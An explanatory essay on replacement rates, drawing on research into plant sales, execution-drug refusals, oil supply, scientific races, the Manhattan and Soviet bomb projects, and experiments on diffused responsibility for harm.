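A manufacturer that wants to stop polluting can close its dirtiest plant, but selling it brings in money. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied what happens to pollution after such a sale. They matched 888 sales of American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020 with the toxic release reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

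Pollution did not fall at the plants that changed owners relative to plants that kept the same owner. This held for both total pollution and pollution per unit of production, and giving more weight to the more toxic chemicals did not change the result. The new owners also made no greater effort to treat the pollution.

Duchin and colleagues checked whether the sale had led either company to clean up its other plants, which could have lowered total pollution, and found no reduction there either. The sellers also did not seem to be getting rid of obsolete plants that would soon have closed, since the plants they sold were as likely to survive as the ones they kept.

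The buyers faced less pressure to reduce pollution. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be privately owned, and 5.1 points less likely to have an ESG rating, which scores a company's environmental, social and governance record for investors. Many were already the seller's joint-venture partners, customers or suppliers, so a company could sell a plant and keep using its products.

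Companies benefited from selling polluting plants. They were more likely to sell one after bad publicity about the environment, and after selling they drew more attention to their environmental policies when they spoke to investors. Their ESG ratings rose by about 22% of a standard deviation, and their chance of facing EPA action fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, compared with an average of 7.4%.

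When a company sells a plant, the replacement rate is close to 100% because the equipment keeps running. If the company would otherwise have closed the plant, the sale increased pollution.

Pressure on owners could still discourage companies from building highly polluting plants in the longer run, an effect that a comparison of existing plants would miss. Buyers seem to pay less for the most polluting plants, and a company that expects a low resale price has less reason to build one. Duchin and colleagues did not measure how many plants this might prevent.

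### Drugs for executions

Companies whose drugs are used in lethal injections are in a different position, because they want to keep selling the same drugs to hospitals. Until 2010, most American states that used lethal injection began the procedure with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. Hospira was its only American manufacturer. After a problem with an ingredient stalled production, the company planned to make the drug in Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions. Hospira could not give one, and in January 2011 it stopped making the drug.

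Oklahoma had already substituted another anaesthetic, pentobarbital, in December 2010, and other states soon followed. Lundbeck, the Danish company that made it, responded in July 2011 by having its distributor refuse orders from prisons. That December the European Union began requiring official permission to export such drugs, to prevent their use in executions. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, tightened its own controls in 2016. By then, according to the campaign group Reprieve, every manufacturer with federal approval to sell a potential execution drug had blocked its sale for that purpose.

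Lethal injection continued despite this nearly complete withdrawal. From 2013 Texas bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and do not need federal approval for each product. Many states passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret, which made willing suppliers easier to find. An execution needs only a few grams of the drug, so one small pharmacy can replace a multinational company.

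Other states switched to midazolam, a sedative whose ability to keep a prisoner unconscious is disputed. In 2014 Clayton Lockett died 43 minutes after his execution began in Oklahoma, and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona. The manufacturers' refusal may therefore have made some executions worse for the prisoners.

South Carolina executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024, and officials blamed the lack of drugs for much of that time. In 2021 the state made the electric chair its default method and added the firing squad as an option, which led to a long court case. It passed a secrecy law in 2023 and obtained pentobarbital within months. It carried out its first execution by firing squad in March 2025. Alabama got around the shortage in January 2024 by becoming the first state to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas.

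The number of executions per year is a poor measure of what the refusals achieved. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, the United States carried out 98 executions in 1999, 46 in 2010, 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021. More than half of the fall from 1999 happened before Hospira left the market. Juries were also imposing far fewer death sentences, and the pandemic interrupted executions in 2020 and 2021. In Texas, which never went without drugs for long, executions still fell from 24 in 2009 to 7 in 2016.

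The number of executions then rose again, to 25 in 2024 and more than 40 in 2025, and Florida accounted for much of the increase. The refusals may still have had an effect. If a state postpones an execution from 2012 to 2024, the total for the whole period is unchanged, but the prisoner has lived 12 more years and had time to win an appeal. The replacement rate could be close to zero over the first ten years and still reach 100% over 15.

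Comparing states that ran out of drugs with states that didn't would not solve the problem either, because the governments most determined to carry out executions probably searched hardest for new suppliers and changed their laws fastest. Their higher execution counts would partly reflect that determination. The refusals caused delays and changes of method in several states, but nobody can tell from the national totals how many executions they prevented.

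### Oil left in the ground

Economists have estimated the replacement rate for fossil fuels more directly than for any of these cases, because governments want to know whether producing less would reduce emissions. But they cannot observe the rate, because if a well in New Mexico closes and a producer abroad pumps slightly more as a result, nothing distinguishes the extra barrels from the rest of its output.

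Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, combined published elasticities of oil supply and demand with emissions data from 586 oil and gas fields. Because the elasticities are uncertain, they ran 1.53 million simulations with different values. In their central estimates, leaving a barrel in the ground avoids 40% to 50% of the emissions from producing and burning it. If the replacement oil is equally polluting, this implies that other producers replace 50% to 60% of the oil left in the ground.

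Canadian oil sands, which are unusually polluting, give a worked example. Each barrel causes about 650 kilograms of emissions. If other oil sands supply the replacement, each barrel left in the ground reduces emissions by about 280 kilograms, which implies that others replace about 57% of the oil. If the replacement comes from fields around the world in proportion to their output, the reduction is about 350 kilograms. For 100 barrels left in the ground, the figures are roughly as follows:

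| | Replaced by other oil sands | Replaced by a mixture of world oil |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the 100 barrels | 65 tonnes | 65 tonnes |
| Barrels that others add | 57 | 57 |
| Emissions from those barrels | 37 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Net fall in emissions | 28 tonnes | 35 tonnes |

World consumption falls by about 43 barrels for every 100 withdrawn in both cases. If the replacement oil is a mixture of world oil, the replacement rate is 57% in barrels but 46% in emissions, because the replacement barrels are cleaner than those withdrawn.

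Under the formula that divides the response between other suppliers and buyers, a rate of 57% means that supply is about 1.3 times as responsive to price as demand is. Only the ratio of the two elasticities matters, so 0.4 for supply and 0.3 for demand give the same rate as 0.8 and 0.6.

For oil sands replaced by other oil sands, the 95% range for the net reduction is wide, from 90 to 460 kilograms per barrel. This corresponds to replacement rates from about 85% down to 30%. At a rate of 30%, supply is less than half as responsive as demand, and at 85% it is nearly six times as responsive. In the older *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions*, Erickson and Lazarus (2014) calculated that each additional barrel produced would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels, which implies a replacement rate of about 40%, within this range.

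Emissions fell in nearly 99% of the simulations by Prest and colleagues. In the exceptions, a relatively clean source closed and a much dirtier one replaced it. Prest and colleagues assume that the oil would have been profitable to produce. If the field was going to close anyway, paying its owner to close it achieves nothing, however low the replacement rate is.

Prest and colleagues consider full replacement implausible as a general rule, because consumers respond to a higher price by driving less or by buying more efficient or electric cars. A cartel with spare capacity might still replace all the lost output by producing more until the price returned to its old level, but replacement would be complete only for as long as the cartel kept up the extra production.

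Cutting demand along with supply can limit replacement, as Prest (2022) explains in *Partners, Not Rivals*. If producers withdraw 100 barrels and consumers also give up 100, nothing pushes the price up, so other producers have no reason to expand. Consumption then falls by the full 100 barrels.

### A court rejects perfect substitution

American officials have sometimes assumed that other suppliers would fully replace what was withdrawn. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for mining, did so when it approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases would extend the lives of two mines that together produced nearly a fifth of the country's coal. Federal law required the bureau to compare the environmental effects of granting and refusing the leases. It concluded that refusing them would make no real difference to national emissions, because power stations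 would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere.

Two environmental groups, WildEarth Guardians and the Sierra Club, challenged this reasoning. In September 2017 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled in their favour in *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management*. The bureau had relied on a government forecast that demand for coal would remain strong, but the forecast did not cover what would happen if so much cheap coal became unavailable. The court also held that the assumption itself was irrational because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. With less Powder River coal on the market, coal would cost more, and some power companies would switch to other fuels.

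The ruling was narrow. The court ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place, and it did not estimate how much of the coal others would replace. The decision would have allowed a replacement rate of 80% or 90% if the bureau had produced evidence for it. But even at 90%, refusing leases this large would have kept a great deal of coal in the ground.

### What separates full from partial replacement

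Replacement is most complete when an asset keeps operating under a new owner, as the polluting plants did. The same could happen when a bank sells a loan to another investor. A company that wants to reduce the activity overall, not just its own part in it, has to shut the asset down or make sure the buyer will.

When the asset does not change hands, the result depends on how much of the supply withdraws. Firms that lost a bank in Operation Choke Point could go to other banks that had no objection to them. Coal companies had fewer alternatives, because the banks that adopted policies restricting coal lending had provided most of the industry's debt. For a similar reason, arms embargoes let fewer weapons through when more sellers join them.

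How much a customer needs can matter as much as how many suppliers remain. One willing pharmacy can supply the few grams of a drug that a prison needs, but most lenders can't provide enough money for a power station. Large and specialised needs leave fewer possible replacements, even in a market with many sellers.

Replacement is also lower when customers can manage with less. Drivers and power companies respond to higher prices by using less fuel or switching to another kind, so other producers replace only part of the oil or coal that one producer withdraws. But a state determined to execute a prisoner hardly responds to the price of the drug. It will pay more, wait for years or change the method, so a company's refusal to supply the drug is more likely to delay the execution than to prevent it.

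## If one scientist or laboratory stops, does the discovery still come, and how much later?

In models of research races, a withdrawal mainly delays the discovery. In practice, the discovery may also never come, or may come in a different form, and we can learn little about one of these outcomes from evidence about the others.

Charles Darwin had worked on natural selection for about 20 years without publishing the theory when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay in 1858 that contained much the same idea. If Darwin had died in 1857, the theory would still have appeared at about the same time. But Wallace's essay was short and lacked most of the evidence that Darwin set out a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. The historian Peter Bowler argued in *Darwin Deleted* (2013) that without Darwin, biologists would still have accepted evolution in the 19th century, but natural selection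 would not have become prominent until the 20th. If Bowler is right, Wallace could have replaced Darwin as the discoverer of natural selection, but not as the person who made other scientists take it seriously.

### Discoveries made more than once

The case for full replacement starts from discoveries that several people made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in an article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?", including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 cases, and Dean Simonton found 1,434 after a decade of searching, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*

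*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the hypothesis Merton drew from his cases, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle, potential multiples". If he is right, a discovery with only one discoverer is an exception and needs explaining. Other people may have been close to the same result but given up, leaving no record, when they learned that someone had beaten them.

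The lists can't confirm this, because they leave out discoveries that nobody duplicated. A thousand multiple discoveries could be most of the important ones ever made or a small fraction of them. Suppose that, over some period, scientists make each possible discovery once on average, independently and at random. They would miss 37% of the possible discoveries, make 37% exactly once, and make 26% two or more times. A historian could compile a long list of multiples, even though 58% of the discoveries made would have had a single discoverer, without whom nobody would have made them in that period.

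Li and colleagues found that a few discoveries in Merton's list, Simonton's list and two modern datasets had far more independent discoverers than chance would produce. Replacement is therefore probably quickest on questions that many people are already pursuing.

Li and colleagues also tried to avoid the problems of hand-made lists by searching the citations of more than 40 million journal articles. They looked for influential papers that had displaced an earlier one, meaning that later authors cited the new paper but not the old one. When several papers displaced the same predecessor, the team counted them as multiple discoveries. They concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions, although funding and institutions affect how and when they happen. But two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, so the method may count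 different discoveries as multiples.

One example from Li and colleagues also shows that two discoverers may not be independent. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix model of DNA, and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling published evidence for a double helix in the same issue of *Nature*. Li and colleagues argue that science would still have advanced if Franklin's version had prevailed. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results without her knowledge, so their model might have come later too if she had never worked on DNA.

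*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 64 of the 80 papers it examined were simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of those 64, however, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications, which leaves 34 papers with an independent rival. The study was testing whether an algorithm could find such cases, so neither figure estimates how common they are in science as a whole.

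Any count also depends on how loosely we define "the same discovery". The historian Thomas Kuhn examined about a dozen people with a claim to discovering the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850. He argued that they had not all discovered the same thing, and that several had found only parts of what later scientists combined into one principle. If one of them had stopped, others would have kept working on related problems, but it is less clear that anyone else would have found that person's part.

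### Two teams, one protein

A better test would include the teams that lost and never published. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found such teams in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and similar molecules. Structural biology is well suited to this test because a protein's shape is a question with one right answer, and most teams find it with the same technique, X-ray crystallography.

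Journals require scientists to upload a protein structure to the archive before publishing it. The archive keeps the structure secret until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later, or for a year if no paper appears. Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if they worked on the same or a very similar protein and the second team uploaded its structure before the first team's became public. The second team therefore had a finished result of its own and could not have copied it from the archive.

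In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data on a pair of linked proteins seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. Irvine caught up and uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week ahead of Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden scientists wrote that the arrangement of the two proteins in Irvine's structure was "essentially identical with ours". If Irvine had dropped out, practically the same result would have become public two months later.

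Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, and in each one a second team had already completed the structure. Since the archive releases even unpublished structures after a year, losing the winner would have delayed the structure by about a year at most. Quality would hardly have suffered, because the losers' structures were on average almost exactly as precise as the winners'. The two groups also came from similar laboratories, with about 28% of winners and 22% of losers working at one of the world's top 50 universities.

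These races involved just under 5% of the 67,297 projects in the study. For the other 95%, no rival had uploaded a finished structure by the time the first one became public. Some of these teams may still have been replaceable, since some rivals had started but not finished, and others may have stayed away on purpose. When structural biology was a small field, an informal code discouraged scientists from working on a protein that another team had already begun to study. Under such a code, a team can seem to have no rivals even though several would start work if it left.

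The contested proteins also tended to be more important. Papers about them averaged 26 citations in their first five years, compared with 17 for the others. A team working on a famous protein is therefore more likely to have a rival close behind than a team working on an obscure one. A scientist who wants to prevent a discovery will usually have a prominent one in mind, and replacement is likely to be fastest for prominent discoveries.

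Losing a race can also change what a team does next. Hill and Stein studied teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a protein structure when a rival's result came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams that had already uploaded when they lost. They used the extra time to add more structures and study what the protein does, and they were more likely to use the winner's structure to work out their own. If the winner had withdrawn, the second team would have supplied the original structure but might not have done as much of this further work.

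The losers here kept much of the reward, although economic models of research races usually assume that the winner takes all of it. Of the winners, 88% published, and the losers were 2.6 percentage points less likely to do so. The losers' papers received 21% fewer citations, which left them with 44% of the pair's total. Their work from the next five years also received 20% fewer citations than the winners' work, and 34% fewer among less experienced scientists.

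The split of credit also depended on reputation. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the two papers' citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46%. A leading laboratory may therefore have good reason to continue a project even if it expects to finish second.

### Faster but less accurate

The companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), uses the same archive to study how competition affects research quality. In its model, scientists who spend longer on a structure make it more accurate but run a greater risk that a rival will publish first. The most promising proteins attract the most teams, so scientists have the strongest reason to rush their work on those proteins.

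As predicted, proteins with more scientific potential attracted more competition, and teams modeled them faster but less accurately. The most competitive projects reached the archive two months sooner than lower-priority ones, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, which suggests that rushing is at least part of the explanation, though important proteins may also be harder to model accurately. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

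Scientists may rush partly because they overestimate the risk of being beaten to publication. In the scooping study, 822 structural biologists estimated, on average, a 27% chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The actual chance was about 3%.

A team that leaves a crowded race may therefore improve the result as well as delay it. If the remaining teams feel less pressure, they may take more care, much as the firms in Lee and Wilde's model spend less when they have fewer rivals. But the other teams have to know that a rival has left, and in a field as secretive as structural biology they often don't.

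### When a leading scientist dies

Replacement is easier in a race because a rival is already working on the same problem. The deaths of leading scientists are a harder test. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger. Those who died had an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculties of American medical schools. The study compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent coauthor was still alive.

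After a star scientist died, coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. *When 'superstar' scientists die* (2008), MIT's account of the research, reports that joint projects already under way were not affected and that the decline appeared only several years later. A study covering only the first year or two might have made the star look fully replaceable.

Output fell most among coauthors who worked on similar topics to the star. The researchers concluded that these coauthors had lost a source of ideas that nobody else replaced. Two other explanations fit the results less well. Coauthors whose star had good connections to the main funding agency did not suffer most, as they should have if they had depended on the star for access to money. If the coauthors had mainly lost a skilled partner on current projects, recent and close collaborators should have lost much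 more than others, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to the star's field. They used 452 deaths, some sudden and some after a long illness. They defined each field as the set of articles with wording and keywords similar to one of the star's recent papers, then compared these fields with those of similar stars who had not died. They left out the star's own papers, so the results describe only what other people published:

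| Authors | Share of the field's papers before the death | Change after the death | Effect on the field's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star's collaborators | 11% | −20.7% | about −2% |
| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% | about +8% |
| Both groups together | 100% | +5.2% | about +5% |

The increase in the total is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. But within five years, the additional papers by outsiders had fully made up for the decline in papers by collaborators.

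Most of the new authors came from other fields rather than from among the star's old competitors, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They worked on the field's usual topics but drew on newer research and ideas from elsewhere, and they rarely built on the star's work. Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. After a star's death, though, fewer outsiders entered if the star's close collaborators controlled access to funding or publication.

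The two studies are consistent because one measures the output of individual coauthors and the other measures the output of whole fields. After a star scientist dies, a coauthor can publish less for the rest of her career while a newcomer publishes more, leaving the field's total number of papers unchanged. But the newcomer does not complete the star's research programme. A result the star was close to reaching may come much later or never, while a different result comes sooner than it would have if the star had lived.

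The newcomers made up for the papers that collaborators did not write, but the figures exclude the papers that the star would have written, so the recovery does not show a replacement rate of 100%. The newcomers would also have done other research if they had not changed fields, so their old fields may have lost what the star's field gained. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to areas such as particle physics, where a few very large teams do most of the work.

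Given these results, a leading scientist who leaves her field to slow it down may not succeed. Her collaborators will probably do less, but her departure may also encourage outsiders with better ideas to enter. A scientist concerned mainly with one application has more reason to expect that leaving will have an effect, because the newcomers are likely to approach the subject differently.

### Losing access to a leader's results

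Scientists also depend on the results of people they have never worked with, so if a leading laboratory stops, its rivals could slow down too. The First World War allows a test of this, because it separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived very late, and conferences excluded scientists from the other side or did not take place. After the war, Allied scientists prolonged the separation by boycotting their former enemies.

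Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, combined lists of the world's university scientists with publications in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately. Scientists had probably just not seen the new papers, because if they had been refusing to cite their enemies, they would have dropped the older papers too.

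The separation affected some fields more than others. American biochemists had relied on leading research from abroad, while American biologists could find more of it at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on research from the enemy side also produced less work that earned a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

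Access to the best research seems to have mattered most. Output fell at least twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers as among those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists also had a larger drop in the number of papers they produced than their colleagues.

War could have reduced output in many other ways, so Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in the same field on the same side, whom the war should have affected similarly. They also found that those who had relied on foreign research were not more likely to die, and that the results held without chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

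This is direct evidence of the negative replacement that can occur when teams learn from each other. But one laboratory stopping would rarely have as large an effect as the war did. Germany alone had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, and the Allies lost access to nearly all its new research at once.

The German scientists also kept working, and their rivals slowed down because results stopped crossing the border. A laboratory that publishes its methods could therefore slow its rivals by keeping new results secret. A laboratory that already keeps everything secret has no such effect when it closes, unless its staff or methods then become available to others.

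### American limits on stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of tissue. Obtaining these cells destroyed embryos, so the government would pay only for research on groups of cells, known as lines, that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with other funding.

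*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used difference in differences to estimate that American scientists published 35% to 40% less stem cell research than they would have without the restrictions on government support. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research then began to recover. The paper found that scientists at elite American institutions and those with foreign partners drove the recovery. These scientists probably had the best access to other money and to cell lines that the government would not support.

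The shortfall in this research appears only in comparison with the growth that the field could have expected under more generous rules. A comparison with the past would miss it because, as Furman and colleagues note in an earlier draft, the 2001 policy also provided the first federal funding for the research.

ITIF (2012), a technology policy institute in Washington, cited the shortfall as evidence that private money does not make up for lower federal spending on research. It called the policy a ban on federal funding, but the older cell lines remained eligible. An opinion article in The Scientist, *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, argued nearly the opposite, saying that the restrictions had increased stem-cell research worldwide by mobilising state governments, companies and philanthropists. California's voters, for example, approved $3 billion for the field in 2004.

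Timing explains some of this disagreement. Other funders did not prevent a large fall in the first two years, but had become important by the middle of the decade. Replacement was also uneven within the United States. A scientist at a wealthy university might carry on with a donor's money, while one at a less wealthy institution might have to change subject.

The estimate covers only American research, so it doesn't measure how much the world lost. Suppose that Americans would have written 100 papers but wrote 62, and that scientists in other countries wrote an extra 19 as a result. Foreign scientists would then have replaced half of the 38 papers that Americans didn't write. They might also have used different methods or studied different diseases.

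The direction of research changed too, although the restrictions may not have been the cause. On the same day in November 2007, a team led by Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto and another led by James Thomson in Wisconsin announced that they had turned ordinary human cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, without using embryos. Objections to destroying embryos had made this kind of result more valuable, but Yamanaka worked in Japan and the objections were much older than Bush's policy. Since the two teams made the discovery independently, either could probably have stopped without delaying it much.

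### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the best-known example of a scientist who stopped working on a weapon for moral reasons. A Pole who had moved to Liverpool in 1939, he joined the British scientists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944. He wrote in a 1985 essay, "Leaving the Bomb Project", that he had supported the work because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

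Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, less than seven months later. Well over 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and by the time he left, the schedule depended mainly on producing enough uranium and plutonium and on getting the plutonium bomb's complicated design to work. The project could absorb his absence, perhaps without anyone having to take over his work.

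Rotblat also could not influence his colleagues by refusing. Security officials suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reasons for leaving. This removed any chance of the spiral that Glover described, in which one refusal leads to others. Rotblat later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. His departure probably does not explain all of this, since several physicists who stayed at Los Alamos until the end also campaigned for arms control afterwards.

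A scientist's absence could have mattered much more at the beginning. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms rather than tonnes of a rare form of uranium. Their memorandum led to a British report in 1941 that helped persuade the United States to commit to building a bomb. Someone else would eventually have made the same calculation. But the American bomb was ready only weeks before Japan surrendered, so with a delay of even a few months, the war could have ended before anyone used it.

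The physicists who joined the Manhattan Project because of Germany also relied on a mistaken prediction about what someone else would do. Germany had decided in 1942, more than two years before Rotblat left, not to attempt a full-scale bomb project, and it never came close to building a weapon. The physicists' fear of a German bomb, which made refusal seem pointless, was reasonable given what they knew.

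### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the Americans. The Soviet project depended heavily on the American one, so its quick success is weaker support for "someone else will do it" than if the Soviets had worked independently.

Soviet leaders learned about the Western work from spies and from a lack of publications. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer contained papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. The government set up a small programme within a year. Stalin gave it the highest priority only in August 1945, after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

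Espionage then helped Soviet scientists catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. Its 1951 test of a lighter, more powerful bomb of its own design makes his estimate more plausible.

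The time saved was limited because a design is useless without material for the bomb. The Soviet Union had mined little uranium before the war, and had to find more and build a reactor before it could make enough plutonium. Knowing what the Americans had done helped its scientists avoid mistakes, but they still had to build the factories.

The estimate of one or two years applies to a case where the Americans built the bomb but kept it secret from Soviet spies. Without an American bomb, Soviet leaders would have had no proof that one could work and would have faced no hostile power armed with one. They would also have had to justify the enormous cost while rebuilding a country devastated by war. The Soviet bomb might then have come many years later. Physicists around the world knew about fission by 1939, so some country would probably have built a bomb eventually, but historians cannot say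 with confidence which country or when.

Even people with full access to the American atomic bomb project disagreed about how quickly others could follow. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought that a country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected the Soviet Union to need as long as 20 years. Bush and Conant were nearly right, but they were predicting how quickly others could follow a country that had already succeeded. It is much harder to forecast how long the world would have waited if that country had never started.

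## How does the belief that one is replaceable change what people do?

Whether others take over an abandoned activity depends partly on what they expect of one another. Suppose ten firms sell a harmful product, and each would rather stop but continues because it expects the other nine to take its customers. If one firm leaves, the others do take its customers, and the replacement rate is close to 100%. If all ten leave, the rate may be close to zero. Each firm is right about the others, but only because they all expect to be replaced. A replacement rate measured after a single departure could therefore be accurate and still not show what would happen if that belief changed.

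Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, give corruption as an example. A citizen who wants an illegal permit needs only one official who takes bribes. Officials take bribes in secret, so an honest one cannot prove to his colleagues that he refuses them. If he is fairly sure that one of them will accept the money, he may accept it himself, and many officials who would have refused if the decision were theirs alone end up corrupt.

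### A mouse's life for ten euros

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people are more willing to cause harm when someone else could do it instead. In a 2013 experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a mouse be killed. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports that 45.9% agreed when they decided alone and 75.9% agreed in a market of buyers and sellers. But the traders had several chances to agree, while people deciding alone had only one. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later found that the difference disappeared when both groups decided repeatedly.

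The 2013 experiment is also weak evidence about the replacement excuse. Its estimate of the market's effect is based on traders' behaviour, which doesn't show whether they were thinking about replacement. They had little reason to think about it. Each could trade only once, so in every pair at least one trader could have reduced the number of deaths by refusing.

Falk, Neuber and Szech designed a more direct test with 252 people, mostly students in Bonn. Of these, 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, simultaneously and without talking. Each person who agreed to the killing received €10, and all eight of the group's mice died if even one person agreed. A refusal therefore saved the mice only if the other seven people refused too. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals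 that would normally have been gassed anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

In the groups, 58.6% agreed, compared with 46.0% of those deciding alone. Every group had at least one member who agreed, so all the groups' mice died. The researchers also asked group members how likely it was that the other seven would all refuse. Those who thought this more likely were much more likely to refuse themselves.

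Falk and colleagues repeated the test with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or give the charity €15. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where a joint donation of €120 went ahead only if everyone gave, 58.3% kept it and no group donated. The groups then learned what had happened and chose again. The share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people who repeated the choice alone.

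In a third version, 30 groups decided one person at a time, and each person could see the earlier choices. As long as everyone before them had given, about a third of people took the money. Once somebody had taken it and destroyed the donation, 145 of the remaining 153 people took the money too. The other eight gave up €10 even though they could no longer save the donation.

### The same people, three outcomes

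Falk and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. A person takes the €10 if it exceeds the value she puts on saving the mice multiplied by the chance she thinks her refusal would save them. If saving them is worth €40 to her, she takes the money whenever she thinks that chance is below 25%. Each person who takes the money makes everyone else's refusal less likely to save the mice, which can lead someone slightly more reluctant to take it too.

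From participants' choices, the researchers estimated how much people valued the mice and how many would refuse whatever the odds (about 14%). They then calculated what would happen if such people decided about eight mice in groups of three instead of eight. There were three possible outcomes, in each of which everybody's beliefs about the others are correct:

| Share who take the money | Chance that one person's refusal saves the mice | Chance that the mice survive |
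|---|---|---|
| 14% | 74% | 64% |
| 66% | 12% | 4% |
| 86% | 2% | 0.3% |

The people and their values are the same in all three rows. Most of them do what they start out expecting the others to do, whether that is refusing or taking the money. The middle outcome is unstable, because a small change in expectations would push the group towards one of the other two outcomes. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that these people cared little about mice.

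In groups of eight, the model has only one outcome, in which almost everyone who doesn't refuse on principle takes the money. But the excuse would be nearly true even if nobody used it. If each of the other seven agreed as often as people deciding alone, there would be only about a 1% chance that all seven refused. The belief therefore affects the outcome most when there are few potential substitutes, because with many, one of them is likely to do the harm whatever the others believe.

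### Markets where others can take over

Ziegler and colleagues studied markets in which each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Each market had five buyers and five sellers. The first trades earned a buyer and seller €3.80 between them, but the profit fell to €0.20 by the last trades.

The experiment compared three markets, with 100 people in each version. Traders could make one trade each in the first and up to three in the second, so one person's refusal lowered the number of trades that were possible. In the third, any trader could make all 15 trades, so others could make every trade that she declined:

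| Limit on each trader | Trades made, as a share of what purely selfish traders would make | Traders who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| One trade | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 99% | 83% |

Without a limit, moral concern had almost no effect on how much people traded. The last nine of the 15 possible trades would cost UNICEF €13.50 and earn the traders €3.60 in total. Only 9% of the people in this market were willing to cancel a donation for €0.20 when they decided alone.

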